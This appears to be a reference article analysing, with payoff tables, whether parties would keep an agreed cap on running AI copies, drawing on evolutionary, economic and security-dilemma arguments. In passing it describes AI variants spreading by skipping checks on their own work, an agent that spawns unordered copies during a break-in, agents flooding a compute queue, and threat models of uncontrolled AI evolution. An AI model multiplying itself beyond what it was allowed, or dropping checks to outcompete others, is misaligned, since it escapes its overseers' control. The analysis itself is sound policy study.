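# The game theory of limits on the number of AI copies

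## What would a limit on AI copies restrict, and why might anyone want one?

A copy cap is an agreed limit on how many AI copies each party may run. An AI copy is one running instance of an AI system, such as a single agent working on a single task. The parties would be AI firms or the states in which those firms operate. As of December 2026, no known agreement caps the number of copies, but arguments from philosophy, economics and evolutionary biology support such a cap. Whether the parties would keep to it is a question for game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. If each party does best to break the cap whatever the others do, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If each does best to keep it as long as the others do, it is an assurance game. If each does best to break it only when the others keep it, it is a game of chicken.

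### Why copies can multiply quickly

A trained AI system is a file containing a very long list of numbers called weights. To start a copy, an operator loads the weights onto a set of computer chips and gives the system a task. The same weights can run as any number of copies at once. Training may be expensive, but the developer pays for it only once, and each further copy costs only the chips and electricity it uses. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a case from September 2026, when OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at the same time on one mathematical problem.

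Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as a human population would in several centuries. Software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware for it, and firms can keep building hardware as long as the work it does pays for its manufacture. A human population that doubles every few decades needs hundreds of years to double fourteen times. Copies that double every week would do so in a little over three months, turning one copy into more than 16,000. In practice, the supply of chips would slow this down, since copies cannot for long multiply faster than the computing power available to run them. An operator can also delete a copy and immediately replace it with the newest version.

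### What a cap would count

It is hard to decide what counts as one copy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household that lets an AI agent speed up its internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and calls on models from other companies, and by the time federal agents arrive to ask about a break-in, some of the systems involved no longer exist. It is unclear whether the original and its copies were one agent or eighteen. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, similarly distinguishes the instance in one conversation from the underlying model that all the conversations share. Arbel and colleagues want the law to group systems by shared goals, because they want to know whom to punish. A cap has a simpler purpose, and it has to count running instances, because a firm could run a million copies from one file and a cap on sets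 of weights would therefore restrict almost nothing.

Even then, a party could comply with the cap and still avoid its effect. Shulman and Bostrom point out that faster hardware runs the same system faster. A firm limited to 1,000 copies could therefore run each at ten times the speed and get roughly the output of 10,000. A workable cap would probably also need to limit the computing power per copy.

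The drafters would also have to choose between limiting how many copies run at once and limiting how many a party starts per day. *Robot Evolution*, an article on the ethics of robots that reproduce, proposes something similar to the daily limit. Robots would have offspring only in central reproduction centres, which could restrict the number built each day or stop reproduction altogether. A limit on copies running at once fits most of the arguments below better, but it would let a party replace its copies as often as it likes.

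### The case for a cap

The main argument for a limit starts from natural selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies to AI the conditions under which biologists expect any population to evolve: its members vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more descendants than others. Exact copies of one file do not vary, but firms train new versions, customers adapt them, and rival companies build on different algorithms and data. Later versions keep much of what earlier ones had. Operators with limited hardware give more of it to the variants that earn more or cost less. In this setting, selection means that variants that multiply faster become more common in the population of AI copies.

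A small advantage is enough. Suppose a variant starts with a share p of all copies and leaves w times as many copies per round as the rest. After t rounds its share is

p·wᵗ / (p·wᵗ + 1 − p).

With p at 1% and w at 1.1, the variant makes up about half the population after 48 rounds and 99% after 97. Suppose the variant gets its advantage by skipping a check on its own work, an omission customers rarely notice. Each operator picks the version that finishes sooner, and the check disappears from the population without anyone deciding to remove it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that if evolution among AIs goes unregulated, whatever reproduces best in the very short run overrides the values of governments and electorates.

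Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a population of 100 self-copying models competed for a fixed budget of computing power over 16 generations. A model could become more common only by leaving more working offspring, which it could do by copying itself more accurately or with less computing power. The experimenters did not score the models for usefulness. Two mutations that made models produce exact copies far more often both spread throughout the population.

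These models had nothing to do except copy themselves, whereas people decide which commercial systems to run, so the experiment is weak evidence about how fast selection would work in the market. It still matters for the design of a cap, because selection happened even though the population stayed at 100 throughout. A cap on numbers does not stop selection among the copies it allows, but it can remove the reward for outgrowing a rival if the parties keep to it. A firm limited to 1,000 copies still chooses which variants to run, but it cannot run more than 1,000 whichever it chooses.

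In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists and computer scientists Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. A cap on copies seems most helpful as a way to keep each party in the position of a breeder. The three want more than that. According to a summary from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, they recommend central human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled AI evolution would be a grave threat, but thought they overstated how near it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty does not justify putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

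Selection might also favour behaviour that people like. In Lo and Zhao's model, an aligned copy uses some of its resources to serve humans, so it multiplies more slowly than a copy that keeps everything for itself. But copies from one lineage share weights and infrastructure, and they tend to fail together. If humans restore the helpful lineages first after such a failure, serving humans helps a lineage recover, and selection can favour it. This holds only while humans can identify helpful copies accurately enough and AI systems still depend on humans for repair. As the AI population grows, limited human repair capacity is spread over more copies. Where AI can keep growing without human help, this dilution can eventually eliminate alignment in the model, which is a reason to limit the number of copies even if selection can favour helpful ones.

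A second argument applies even if the copies' characteristics don't drift. It goes back to Thomas Malthus's claim that population tends to grow until the food supply checks it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if firms keep making digital workers until the last one earns only what it costs to run, wages could fall towards that running cost, which may be too little for a human to live on. A basic income would not solve the problem if the new minds had an equal claim to it, because as their number grew, each payment would shrink below what a human needs.

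It is debatable how badly this would go for humans. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggests that humans with some investments would do quite well if they could keep their property and did not multiply too much themselves. That helps people who own capital but not those who live on wages, and it leaves less for any purpose that does not pay for itself.

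In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel extends the argument to minds that have no interest in reproducing. He notes that evolutionary pressure requires only heritable traits that affect reproduction and different rates of reproduction. Once one lineage grows exponentially, all others must compete with it for resources, which are finite even for a civilisation that spreads at nearly the speed of light. He does not predict that the competition will be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. But he guesses that a future without such competition would be unstable, because a single fast-growing lineage is enough to restart it. One party that stays outside a copy cap, or breaks it, might therefore undo the restraint of all the others.

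If some AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, restricting their reproduction in this way might be unfair. Shulman and Bostrom address this concern with a thought experiment. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, societies would surely limit how often they did it, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's upkeep or by issuing permits under a quota. If such limits would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce that quickly, they may be acceptable for digital minds that can. The later *Propositions* accordingly treat freedom of reproduction as a right that needs adapting to AI. The selection and Malthusian arguments don't depend on AI systems having rights, but both are harder to act on if they do.

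### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson wants the selection pressure that a cap would hold back. He thinks the dominant world culture has too little variety and faces too little selection, so it drifts into habits that serve it badly. He stresses falling fertility as a symptom, and expects world population to shrink within decades and a long pause in innovation to follow. Digital minds that anyone could copy whenever it was profitable would restore selection pressure. Strong limits on reproduction would prevent this and leave governments to manage cultural change, which Hanson doubts they can do well. People who fear digital minds also tend to want them obedient and tied to present-day values, which to him looks much like slavery. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he asks anyone tempted to disown such descendants to study their lives in some detail first.

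Part of this objection is hard to answer. Anyone who wants a permanent, worldwide limit should explain how a culture would correct its mistakes without competition, and what it would owe to the minds it limits. The objection is much weaker against a cap that a few firms or states adopt for some years, on systems whose numbers they already decide. The argument also has a gap, because selection favours whatever multiplies, and that need not be healthy by Hanson's standards or anyone else's. Bostrom makes the related point, in the chapter the reading group was discussing, that good things that evolved in the past may not survive selection in new circumstances.

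### Who would agree, and what they discuss now

Participants in the same reading group also argued over enforcement. One thought that limits on reproduction could last only under a single world power. Another suggested making each lineage pay for its own copies, but someone replied that this also assumes somebody with a monopoly of force. No such power exists above states, and although firms are subject to a government, their rivals may be subject to a different one. A cap among states or rival firms would therefore have to depend largely on each party's own interest in keeping it, and a party that limits itself alone may fall behind. Bostrom and Shulman raise the same worry about rules to protect digital minds, so they prefer multilateral action.

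Current proposals limit quantities other than the number of copies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, restricts training according to the number of computing operations it uses, which its drafters chose because it is relatively easy to define and measure. A firm could still train a system just under the threshold and then run as many copies as its chips allow. A limit on the computing used to run trained systems would come closer to a copy cap.

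Diplomacy has dealt mostly with pace and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' coming meeting. Two months later, Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) reported that five years of AI safety talks had brought no progress.

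### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

Two bakeries on the same street agree to stay shut on Sundays. Each can keep the agreement or open anyway. The table gives each bakery's weekly profit in euros, with A's first.

| | B stays shut | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays shut** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 700 / 1,200 |
| **A opens** | 1,200 / 700 | 900 / 900 |

These profits are the payoffs. In general, a payoff measures everything a party cares about in an outcome, which for a state might include its security as well as its income. A party's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given the other's choice. A's best reply is to open if B stays shut, because 1,200 beats 1,000, and also if B opens, because 900 beats 700. A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best reply to everything the other party might do. Opening is dominant for both bakeries.

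A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither party gains by changing its choice alone. Here the only equilibrium is for both to open, although each would earn more if both stayed shut.

Now suppose the town fines a bakery €250 for opening alone, but fines neither when both open. A lone opener makes €950, which is less than the €1,000 it would make by staying shut, while the best reply to an open rival is still to open. Neither bakery has a dominant strategy any more, and there are two equilibria, one with both shut and one with both open. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Two parties to a copy cap face a payoff table with the same structure, where keeping the cap corresponds to staying shut and breaking it corresponds to opening.

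## Which payoffs make it a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or chicken?

Fearon notes that scholars of cooperation between states usually describe problems such as trade and arms control with small payoff tables like the bakeries'. Nobody seems to have published one for copy caps, so the model below is original to this reference. It is small enough to work through by hand and is meant to show which quantities determine whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or chicken.

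### A model with two parties

Suppose two firms, A and B, have agreed to run at most 1,000 AI copies each. Each firm chooses once whether to keep the cap or break it by running 500 more, without first seeing the other's choice.

A firm that breaks the cap gets extra output, b, which is the value of its 500 extra copies' work minus the cost of chips and electricity. It also gets an advantage over its rival, a, for instance because customers switch to the firm with more capacity. For two states, a might be military or diplomatic weight. The rival loses a, and if both break the cap, their advantages cancel out. The gain from breaking, G, is a + b.

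Selection, by contrast, lowers payoffs. Extra copies give fast-multiplying variants more room to spread, which harms both firms no matter which one broke the cap. Each firm's total harm is h1 if one firm breaks the cap and h2 if both do, so a second violator adds h2 − h1.

If both firms keep the cap, each gets 0, so every other payoff measures a change from that situation. A's payoff comes first.

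| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0 / 0 | −a − h1 / G − h1 |
| **A breaks** | G − h1 / −a − h1 | b − h2 / b − h2 |

If B keeps the cap, A gets G − h1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it, so A does better to break it if G is greater than h1. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses the same test for agreements not to race for AI: a state defects if its better chance of winning matters more to it than the extra risk of catastrophe.

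If B breaks the cap, A gets b − h2 by breaking it too and −a − h1 by keeping it. Breaking is better if

b − h2 > −a − h1, which rearranges to G > h2 − h1.

B causes the first harm whatever A does, so A's choice depends only on whether its gain exceeds the harm that its own breach would add.

The two comparisons match a distinction that the political scientist Robert Jervis drew in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), where he wrote that the prisoner's dilemma contains both offensive and defensive incentives to defect. In the model, a party has an offensive motive if G exceeds h1, because it would gain by breaking the cap against a rival that keeps it. It has a defensive motive if G exceeds the added harm, because it would lose by keeping the cap against a rival that breaks it. Which game the parties are in depends on which of these motives they have.

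| | G is greater than h2 − h1 | G is less than h2 − h1 |
|---|---|---|
| **G is greater than h1** | prisoner's dilemma, or deadlock if b is also greater than h2 | chicken |
| **G is less than h1** | assurance game | harmony |

Each firm gets 0 if both keep the cap and b − h2 if both break it. If b exceeds h2, the game is a deadlock, because both firms are better off without a cap.

No other game can arise in the model. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that there are exactly 12 symmetric games with two players and two choices if each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. Seven of them would need an odd assumption here, such as that a firm profits when only its rival breaks the cap, or that a second violator reduces the harm.

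*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses two thresholds for each state, one for when its rival pauses and one for when its rival races.

### The prisoner's dilemma: temptation

For the first four games, let a be 3 and b be 1, perhaps in billions of dollars, so G is 4. Suppose the first harm is 3 and the total harm is 5. The added harm is then 2, and G exceeds both the first harm and the added harm.

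| h1 = 3, h2 = 5 | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0 / 0 | −6 / 1 |
| **A breaks** | 1 / −6 | −4 / −4 |

If B keeps the cap, A gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. If B breaks the cap, A loses 4 by breaking it too and 6 by keeping it. Breaking the cap is dominant for both firms, so in the only equilibrium both break it and lose 4 each, although they would lose nothing if both kept it.

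The prisoner's dilemma is named after two prisoners whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if they both inform than if they both keep quiet. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* applies the same payoffs to national defence, where each citizen would rather let the others pay, and a state solves the problem by taxing everyone. A government could similarly force its own firms to obey a cap on AI copies, but it could not force other states to do so.

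Trust doesn't help in this game, because A would gain by breaking the cap even if it were certain that B would keep it. The firms have to change the payoffs instead, and they may be able to do so themselves. Suppose each firm posts a bond that it forfeits if it breaks the cap. A bond of 1.5 turns the lone breaker's gain of 1 into a loss of 0.5, which removes the offensive motive. Breaking the cap is still the best reply to a rival that breaks it (−5.5 against −6), so the firms are now in an assurance game. A bond of 2.5 would lower the payoff from that reply to −6.5, which would remove the defensive motive too. The game would then be harmony, in which each firm does best by keeping the cap whatever the other does.

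The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, mentions other ways to change payoffs. Parties can publicise an agreement, so that they lose more by breaking it, or invest in assets that lose their value if the agreement collapses. Oye also warns that a party that gives up its means of exploiting others may become easier to exploit. A firm that sold its spare chips to prove it would keep the cap would be slower to respond if its rival exceeded it.

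*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development that benefits both countries, although each has an incentive to advance in secret. In this model, the pause can hold if each country's gain from it is at least the cost of monitoring the other closely enough to make cheating unattractive. Even then, a race remains an equilibrium.

### The assurance game: mistrust

Now suppose the first violator causes most of the harm, with a first harm of 6 out of a total of 8. The added harm is still 2. G is less than the first harm but greater than the added harm, so only the defensive motive remains.

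| h1 = 6, h2 = 8 | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0 / 0 | −9 / −2 |
| **A breaks** | −2 / −9 | −7 / −7 |

A firm that breaks the cap alone loses 2, so neither firm gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. But if the other firm breaks the cap, a firm loses 9 by keeping it and 7 by breaking it too. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both firms keep the cap and one in which both break it, and both firms prefer the first.

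Jervis takes the older name for the assurance game, the stag hunt, from a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one may still leave because he doubts that another will stay. Jervis adds that voicing this doubt can make matters worse, because hunters who hear that someone distrusts them have more reason to expect him to leave.

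The model also gives the amount of confidence a firm needs. If q is the probability that the rival keeps the cap, keeping it is better when

q > (G − (h2 − h1)) / (h1 − (h2 − h1)).

With these numbers the threshold is 2/4, so each firm needs to be more than 50% sure that the other will keep to the limit. If the first harm were 4.5 and the added harm still 2, the threshold would be 2/2.5, or 80%. Both cases are assurance games, but in the second a rumour could easily break the agreement.

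In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling worked through a similar problem for nuclear war. In his example, a man takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. Schelling's payoff table for surprise attack is an assurance game in which each side gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, 0 if both attack and −0.5 if only the other attacks.

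He then gave each side a known probability of attacking even after deciding not to, through irrationality or by mistake. At 20% for each, holding back is worth 0.64 to a side whose rival also means to hold back, while attacking is worth 0.4. At 80% the figures are 0.04 and 0.1, so attacking is better, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. The change comes at 50%. Rational players with these payoffs both hold back as long as each side's probability is below that, and both attack if either side's is above it. Each side's fear of the other's fear does not build on itself and gradually make war more likely, as Schelling had wondered it might.

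The same arithmetic applies to a copy cap, which a party might break by accident because an AI agent can start copies that nobody ordered, like the household agent with its seventeen copies. If the first harm is 6, the agreement can hold as long as each side's chance of an unintended breach is below 50%. If the first harm is 4.5, that chance must be below 20%. Better control over its own systems would therefore help a party keep its rival in the agreement. Inspections help for a similar reason, and Jervis thought them useful where each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to.

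### Chicken: a contest over who gives way

Suppose instead that one violator does little damage but two do a great deal. The first harm is 1 and the total harm is 7, so the added harm is 6. G exceeds the first harm but not the added harm, so only the offensive motive remains.

| h1 = 1, h2 = 7 | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0 / 0 | −4 / 3 |
| **A breaks** | 3 / −4 | −6 / −6 |

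If its rival keeps the cap, a firm gains 3 by breaking it. If its rival breaks the cap, the firm loses 4 by keeping it and 6 by breaking it too, so it does better to keep the cap. In both equilibria one firm breaks the cap and the other keeps it, and each firm would prefer to be the one that breaks it.

In the story behind the name, as Oye retells it, two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road, and the one who swerves is the chicken. If neither swerves, both are badly hurt. Each driver wants the other to believe that he will not swerve, and Jervis lists some ways to create that belief: committing oneself in advance, seeming irrational, manipulating communication, or pretending not to understand the situation. A firm in this position might sign long contracts for work that needs 1,500 copies and then tell its rival that it cannot get out of them.

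If both firms try this at once, both can end up breaking the cap. If neither can convince the other and each chooses at random, then in equilibrium each keeps the cap with a probability of 40%. Both then break it 36% of the time, and each loses 2.4 on average.

Inspections could do harm in chicken, even though the reassurance they provide sustains an agreement in an assurance game. A firm that is certain its rival is keeping the cap knows it can gain 3 by breaking the cap, unless the rival can respond in time.

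Worse consequences don't always make an agreement safer. Jervis shows that if the costs of a breakdown become so high that both sides rank it last, the game turns into chicken, and each can exploit the other's fear of disaster. A valuable partnership can give the same leverage. His example is Charles de Gaulle, who won concessions from France's partners by threatening to break up the Common Market. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, whom Oye cites, analysed crisis bargaining at length through such payoff structures in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977).

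Which game results depends on how the harm is divided as well as on its size. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the first violator causes a harm of 3 and the total harm is 5. Suppose the total rises to 8. If the first violator causes the extra harm, h1 becomes 6 and the result is the assurance game. If the second violator causes it, h1 stays at 3, the harm the second violator adds becomes 5, and the result is chicken. Identifying the game therefore requires an estimate of how much harm one violator would cause, even if uncontrolled copying is known to be disastrous.

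### Harmony and deadlock

In a harmony game, a party would keep to the limit even without an agreement. For example, if the first harm is 5 and the total harm is 10, the added harm is also 5, and G is less than both the first harm and the added harm.

| h1 = 5, h2 = 10 | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0 / 0 | −8 / −1 |
| **A breaks** | −1 / −8 | −9 / −9 |

Keeping the cap is dominant, and the only equilibrium is for both firms to keep it. A firm would still be hurt if its rival broke the cap. If B did so by mistake, A would lose 8 and B only 1, but A would lose 9 if it broke the cap too. Oye uses the word "harmony" more narrowly, for cases where each side would rather cooperate alone than defect alone, as a convinced free trader would rather be alone in opening markets than alone in protecting them. No firm can have that preference in this model, because a lone breaker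 always takes something from its rival.

The game becomes deadlock if the extra copies are much more productive and much less harmful. For example, if a = 3, b = 4, the first harm is 1 and the total harm is 2, then G = 7.

| a = 3, b = 4, h1 = 1, h2 = 2 | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0 / 0 | −4 / 6 |
| **A breaks** | 6 / −4 | 2 / 2 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, breaking the cap is dominant, and the only equilibrium is for both firms to break it. But here both do better in that equilibrium, with 2 each, than if both kept the cap, so they have no common interest in enforcing one. Outsiders harmed by the extra copies may still want a cap, but they are not players in this game.

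Deadlock is easily mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma from outside, because governments may negotiate over agreements they do not want. By May 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concludes from declassified American documents that the United States did not favour an agreement, so the game was not a prisoner's dilemma. Oye advises considering deadlock before asking why the parties to a conflict missed a shared benefit. If AI safety talks went five years without progress, the game could be either deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma.

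### The same dispute over the AI race

People who think an agreement on AI is hopeless often argue that if we do not build it, someone else will, and that this would be worse. This argument applies only when the rival breaks the agreement. It can establish a defensive motive for racing, but players in an assurance game have that motive too. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a party would also gain by racing against a rival that had stopped.

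Jervis found the same gap in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build one.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, supplies the missing case for superintelligence. In its basic model, the winner of the race takes W from the loser, and two racers are equally likely to win. With probability p the winner loses control of its AI, and both sides then lose D. These payoffs match the copy model exactly if a is (1 − p)W, b is 0, and the first harm and total harm are both pD. Because only the winner's AI matters, the added harm from a second racer is zero, and racing is the best reply to a racer whenever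 the winner has any chance of keeping control.

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (1 − p)W exceeds pD and an assurance game if it is less than pD, so the threshold is p = W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of losing control passes 10%. The severity of defeat does not affect this threshold, because a side deciding whether to race against a rival that has stopped is not at risk of defeat.

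*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues the opposite. Overfishing starts as a prisoner's dilemma, but an overfished sea is worth little to anyone, so the reward for breaking a quota shrinks until fishing sustainably is the best outcome for everybody. The essay argues that with artificial general intelligence the dilemma is permanent, because using AI does not exhaust it, the race may have only one round, and rivals cannot easily see each other's lead. But it concedes that winning is valuable only if the winner can control what it builds, and that racing makes this less likely. If both sides came to believe that, the game could become an assurance game. The two authors disagree less about game theory than about what the decision-makers believe.

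Neither version applies unchanged to copying. Extra copies do ordinary paid work, so b is greater than zero even if nobody wins anything decisive. The added harm may also be greater than zero, since a second party's extra copies could increase the harm from selection, not just determine whose copies cause it. Chicken and harmony are therefore possible. The forum poster similarly acknowledged in the comments that harmony would be possible in the race if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause a catastrophe.

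### What the model leaves out

The parties in the model are equal. Cobben and colleagues defend this kind of simplification as a way to separate the problem of whether to cooperate from differences in power or information, but it also leaves out cases in which one party faces a prisoner's dilemma and the other does not. Another assumption is that when one party breaks the limit, its rival loses exactly what it gains. If the rival loses a different amount, l, the offensive motive still depends on whether a + b exceeds h1, but the defensive motive depends on whether b + l exceeds the added harm. A state that would be ruined by falling behind could then have a strong reason to break the limit after another state does, but no reason to break it first.

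Each party chooses only once. Oye notes that only the order of the payoffs matters for a single choice, so a temptation of 1 and a temptation of 100 both make a prisoner's dilemma. If the parties meet again and can respond to a breach, the sizes of the payoffs matter too.

A real party could also exceed a cap of 1,000 by ten copies or by a million, and the size of the breach might change the game. Suppose the gain from breaking is 4 times the size of the breach and the first harm is 3 times its square. A breach of size 1 is then tempting, because the gain is 4 and the harm is 3, but a breach of size 2 gains only 8 against a harm of 12. Under payoffs like these, the parties might avoid large violations while small ones became routine.

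Finally, the model assumes that both sides know the payoffs. Harrison Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international problems scholars apply them to. More recently, Cobben and colleagues had a language model sort 1,612 recorded AI risks by the standard games that could plausibly describe them. It found strategic interaction between several parties in 604 of the risks, and matched each of those to about three games on average. Without estimates of G, h1 and h2, a verbal description of a copy cap would probably fit several games too.

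## How much does a party gain by copying more than its rivals?

If the gain from breaking the cap, G, grows while the harm from selection stays the same, the game between the parties changes in stages. Suppose the first harm is 3 and the added harm is 2. The game is harmony if G is below 2, an assurance game if G is between 2 and 3, and a prisoner's dilemma if G is above 3. If the first harm is 1 and the added harm is 6, the middle stage, from 1 to 6, is chicken instead. Deadlock requires the extra output, b, to exceed the total harm by itself, so a large G is not enough.

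Nobody seems to have measured G for a copy cap. But there is some evidence on how much work extra copies do, and some theory on when that work gives one party power over another and when a lead grows by itself.

### How much work extra copies add

Thousands of copies can work on a single task. In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they found a solution in about 88 hours, after sending 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The company put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which is at least hundreds of dollars per agent. Staff divided the agents into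 groups, encouraged them to try different approaches and passed the most useful ideas between groups. Nearly 100 agents had already solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. But without a smaller team's attempt at the harder problem, we can't tell how much the last 9,000 agents contributed.

Controlled experiments have used much smaller teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams given the same total computing budget. Compared with one agent, the best team did 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, while the worst did 70% worse on a planning task in which each step depends on earlier ones. Team members have to compress what they know into messages, and each gets a smaller share of the budget. Teams of independent agents also amplified errors 17.2 times,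 compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator that checked the work. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an older open model got 61% of abstract algebra questions right in a team of two, 73% in a team of four and 65% in a team of eight.

Kim's teams shared a fixed budget, whereas a firm that breaks a cap adds computing power, so these results don't show that extra copies are worthless to a firm. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) comes closer to that case because it compares teams of 10 and 20 agents. In the larger teams, total output was generally higher for competent models, but efficiency per agent was lower for every model. For GPT-5-mini, it fell from 95% to 30%.

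Newer models coordinate better, though the kind of task still matters. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, and the strongest model's team found 266. Each flaw is a separate discovery, so one agent's failure does not hold up the others. When Anthropic asked teams to build a computer game, the share of finished work that made it into the game fell as teams grew from 10 agents to 80, and it fell steeply for older models. Some newer models avoided conflicts mainly by hardly touching each other's files.

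Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity flooded the queue. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 of them. Better organisation can help. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that dozens of agents writing a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem kept losing track of the project. They worked together effectively once they had a shared map of which statements still needed proof.

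Much commercial work needs no coordination between copies, since a firm with 1,500 copies can serve 1,500 customers separately. Demand limits the gain from adding copies, because each one needs paying customers and more supply lowers the price.

A simple formula can represent both limits. Suppose the value of a firm's output is proportional to n^θ, where n is the number of copies and θ (theta) determines how much value additional copies add. Doubling the copies doubles the value if θ is 1 and adds less if θ is lower. Assume 1,000 copies produce work worth 10 and cost 3 to run, so 500 more cost 1.5. The table keeps the advantage over the rival at 3, the first harm at 3 and the total harm at 5.

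| θ | Value of the extra work | b, after running costs | G | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 6.50 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3.75 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.25 | 1.07 | −0.43 | 2.57 | assurance game |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | −1.09 | 1.91 | harmony |

In the last two rows, the extra copies cost more than they earn. A firm would run them only to get ahead of its rival, and in these examples that advantage alone does not justify breaking the cap first.

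### When output becomes power over a rival

Extra work can be very valuable and still give its producer little advantage. OpenAI published its proof, so its competitors can read and build on it. The advantage OpenAI could gain was mostly reputation, and Axios reports a dispute over the credit. Rivalry over reputation can still motivate copying. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved.

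A state whose copies find a list of unknown security flaws could keep it secret and use it to break into a rival's systems, or publish it and help everyone repair them. So *a* can be large or almost zero for the same copies doing the same work, depending on what their owner does with the results. For firms, *a* also depends on whether customers can easily switch and whether the rival has spare capacity to win them back.

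A small lead matters more if it grows by itself. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dictate terms to the rest, through economic growth alone. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI can do most work, output can buy more AI labour, which produces more output, and growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. The essay illustrates this with the equation

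Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed. Suppose k is 0.1 and two isolated economies start at 1.5 and 1. After five years they are at 6 and 2, and after six years at 15 and 2.5. The leader starts half as large again as its rival and ends up six times as large.

Trade weakens this effect, because countries that trade grow together. A country could outgrow the rest of the world by itself only if it had more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, which the essay estimates could rise to about 70% if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain. The more serious obstacle is that followers copy the leader's technology. DeepSeek, for example, built its R1 model by adopting and improving American training techniques. The essay tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if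 it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading and gave up profitable sales to do so. It considers this less likely for a single company, though still "strikingly plausible".

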